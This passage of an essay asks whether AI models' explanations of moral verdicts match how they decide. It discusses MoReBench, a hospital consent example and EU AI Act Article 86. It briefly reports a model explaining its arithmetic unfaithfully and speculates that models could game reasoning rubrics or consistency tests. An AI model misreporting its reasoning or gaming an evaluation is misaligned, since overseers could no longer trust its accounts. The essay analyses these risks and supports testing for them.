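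A model may learn to reach verdicts and to explain them separately. It learns to explain from text written by all sorts of people, including many who argued well but behaved badly, and later training may shape its verdicts by other means. This seems to be why Claude 3.5 Haiku added numbers one way and described doing it another way. One difficulty Haas and colleagues identify is the "facsimile problem", that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it.

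The contrast with people is one of degree, though. Barristers learn to argue for conclusions they don't hold, and Joan, the school secretary, learned to judge without learning to explain. Developers can also try to teach models to judge and to explain together. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models, generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules and aims for what it calls "practical wisdom". Where it does lay down rules, it tries to explain them, in the hope that Claude will understand and ideally agree. When Anthropic announced that it was replacing the previous version, a list of standalone principles, it said that models need to understand why people want them to behave in certain ways in order to judge well in new situations.

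Annas gives almost the same argument for telling an apprentice why the pipe goes on the left. But Anthropic also compares Claude to senior professionals, whom people trust to judge from experience without a checklist, and this comparison fits the Dreyfus brothers' account of expertise. Anthropic admits that relying on judgment sacrifices some "predictability, transparency, and evaluability", and keeps some firm rules for cases where mistakes would be especially serious.

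The constitution describes only what Anthropic hopes for. Better evidence comes from the experiment in which training a model to state ethical principles also improved its behaviour, apparently because the same internal patterns were used for both. If this is common, the figures for models will be closer to those for people. But the officer can't tell from the model's explanation how closely its training linked explaining to judging.

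### Marking the reasoning

Researchers have begun to score models' moral reasoning directly. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 scenarios, from a friend's well-meant but unappetising dinner to a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three people trained in moral philosophy wrote the marking criteria, at least 20 for each scenario and 23,018 in all. The criteria cover such things as whether the reasoning identifies who is affected, weighs conflicting considerations, and avoids recommending anything harmful. Each has a weight from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for something essential, and there are no marks for reaching a particular verdict. Another language model, GPT-oss-120b, applies the criteria, mostly to the chain of thought rather than the final answer.

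The researchers tested the marking scheme by having experts write poor, middling and good reasoning about 30 of the scenarios, and the scores differed across the three levels as intended. They then asked other experts to reason equally well to the opposite conclusions. The two sets of good reasoning averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. The scheme therefore doesn't favour one side, which makes it a fair way to mark an ethics essay, but the result also confirms part of what opponents say. Because experts could reason carefully to either answer, the officer could be confident from a high score that the model had considered what a philosopher would consider, but not that she should refuse the university.

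The models tested in *MoReBench*, all from 2025 or earlier, satisfied about 80 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harmful recommendations. They did worst at weighing considerations against one another, where they satisfied less than half of the criteria on average (the paper gives both 41.5 and 47.9 per cent). Scores had almost no relation to how well the same models did in mathematics or programming. In a case about AI chess tutors, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the ordinary causal link that pupils who rely on a tutor too much may stop thinking for themselves and so play worse in tournaments.

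The largest model did not score highest in any of the five model families. The researchers suggest that larger models can work more out without writing it down, while smaller ones have to spell out each step and so meet more of the criteria. When they corrected the scores for length, the largest model came top in four of the five families. If they are right, the uncorrected benchmark repeats the mistake Stichter accused Annas of making, since it penalizes those who reach a good judgment without putting all of it into words. But the larger models may instead have considered less. The scores don't show which explanation is correct, because the benchmark doesn't measure whether the verdict was good. For models such as GPT-5 and Claude, the marker also mostly saw a summary of the chain of thought rather than the original.

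Marking schemes of this kind could easily become training rewards. *MoReBench* cites earlier work that trained models on such schemes as one of its inspirations. A model trained to satisfy the criteria might learn to weigh considerations better, or it might just learn to list many of them because that earns higher marks.

Identifying what matters may be harder for models than discussing it. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticize most tests for using ready-made moral scenarios that leave a model little to find. They compared six models with professional philosophers and with people who had no special training. When they hid the morally relevant features among irrelevant details, several of the models did significantly worse than people at picking them out. If the university's request were a forty-page application that mentioned only on page 31 that the consent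 form covered treatment alone, a model that could write well about consent would still be no help to the officer if it missed that detail.

### Whether people get off more lightly

Before the hospital bought the model, a committee decided such requests and wrote only "not approved" in its letters. The university might ask why a machine should have to give reasons when the committee didn't.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, raise this as a general objection. They value transparency, but worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument in two steps so as to oppose it:

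1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI systems should be more transparent.

The experiments with stockings and switched photographs support the claim that human decisions are opaque. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think algorithms bother us more than human judges, recruiters and doctors do because we wrongly believe we understand how people decide.

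The second step is weaker, because if neither the committee nor the model explains itself, perhaps both should. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh go further and defend a double standard, arguing that algorithms should be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation.

There are good reasons to ask for more from a model than from the committee's chairman. The officer has known the chairman for ten years. She knows that he worries about the same things as other people, and that he would be ashamed if a patient suffered through his carelessness. He also decides for only one hospital, whereas a fault in the model could affect every hospital that uses it at once. These are reasons to want more evidence about the model, but if a fluent justification is weaker evidence of judgment in a model than in a person, asking for more justifications is a poor way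 to get it. The officer would do better to test the model by varying her requests, which she can't easily do with the chairman.

European law already treats decisions differently when an AI system has contributed to them. *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by RGPD, lets a person demand an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision about her. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The listed systems include many used in employment, education and essential services. The article does not cover decisions made without such a system.

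The organisation owes her an explanation of the part the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. An employer that just forwarded the model's own paragraph might mislead her about both.

The right formally took effect on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). An amending law does not change Article 86 (Council of the European Union, 2026), but it postpones the rules that classify these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). Because the right applies only to high-risk systems, it is unclear how much anyone can use it before then.

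### Treating a reason as a prediction

The officer can test the model's reasons instead of simply trusting or ignoring them. She can treat the explanation as a prediction, much as Mayne and colleagues did. If the model advised refusal because the patients hadn't consented, its advice should tend to change when they have, but not when only an irrelevant detail changes. Haas and colleagues call for evaluations that try to show where models fail as well as ones that confirm what they can do.

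In an invented example, the officer collects 20 requests that the model advised refusing for lack of consent. She resubmits each one three times, each time in a new conversation: once unchanged, once with only the lead researcher's name changed, and once with only the consent changed, so that the patients have agreed to this use of their records.

| What she changes | Requests on which the verdict changes |
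|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 of 20 |
| The researcher's name | 3 of 20 |
| Whether the patients consented | 14 of 20 |

The first row shows how often verdicts change by chance, which gives her a baseline for the others. Changing the name had about as much effect as changing nothing, while changing the consent had far more. If the name and the consent were equally likely to alter a verdict, a gap as wide as 14 to 3 would come up by chance at most about once in 80 tries. She can conclude that consent affects this model's advice, which matches the model's stated reasons, but she can't be as sure how much, because with only 20 requests the true rate could be anything from just under half to nearly nine in ten.

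If 4 verdicts had changed with the consent and 3 with the name, the model would have been citing a consideration that hardly affected its verdicts. If 15 had changed with the consent and 13 with the name, almost any change to the case could have altered the model's verdict, so the 15 changes would not have shown that consent was especially important.

Suppose that for four of the six requests on which the model still advised refusal, its explanation is now that the records contain dates of birth and postcodes, which could identify people. The original explanation may have been true but incomplete, since there may have been two grounds for refusal, each sufficient by itself. The officer can check by resubmitting each request without the dates and postcodes, and also without consent. If the model still advises refusal, lack of consent was enough. Suppose that for the other two requests, the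 model repeats the explanation that the patients never consented, although the requests now include their consent. She then has good reason to think that something else was driving those two verdicts.

Even 20 out of 20 would not show that the advice was good. Suppose a batch of blood is contaminated, and the health authority asks for the names of everyone who received it. A model that always refused to release them without consent would explain its refusal accurately, but people would go untreated because it refused. To find out whether the model gives consent the right weight, the officer has to include cases like this and decide for herself what the answer should be. She also has to decide which details are irrelevant. A researcher's name clearly is, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it matters that the patients are children.

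The counts also don't show whether the model responds to consent or only to the word. She could add a request in which every patient signed the form only after a nurse said that anyone who didn't would wait longer for treatment. If the model approves that request, it was reacting to signatures. She can keep inventing harder cases, and each one the model gets right makes mere imitation less likely, but they can't rule it out, however many she tries.

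A test like this would be a better training target than readers' approval, because a model can't pass it with eloquence alone; its explanations have to match what it does. But a model could also pass by simplifying its judgments. If it let consent settle every request, its explanations would predict its verdicts perfectly, but it would be a worse adviser than one that sometimes weighed the risk of an outbreak against a missing consent signature and explained itself badly.

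The officer can use the test to judge how far to rely on the model's stated reasons, but the university still deserves an answer. If she refuses the request, "our model usually responds to consent" does not justify the refusal. She will have to check the admission forms, decide whether the missing consent is a good enough reason to hold up the research, and explain her decision in a letter she is prepared to defend.
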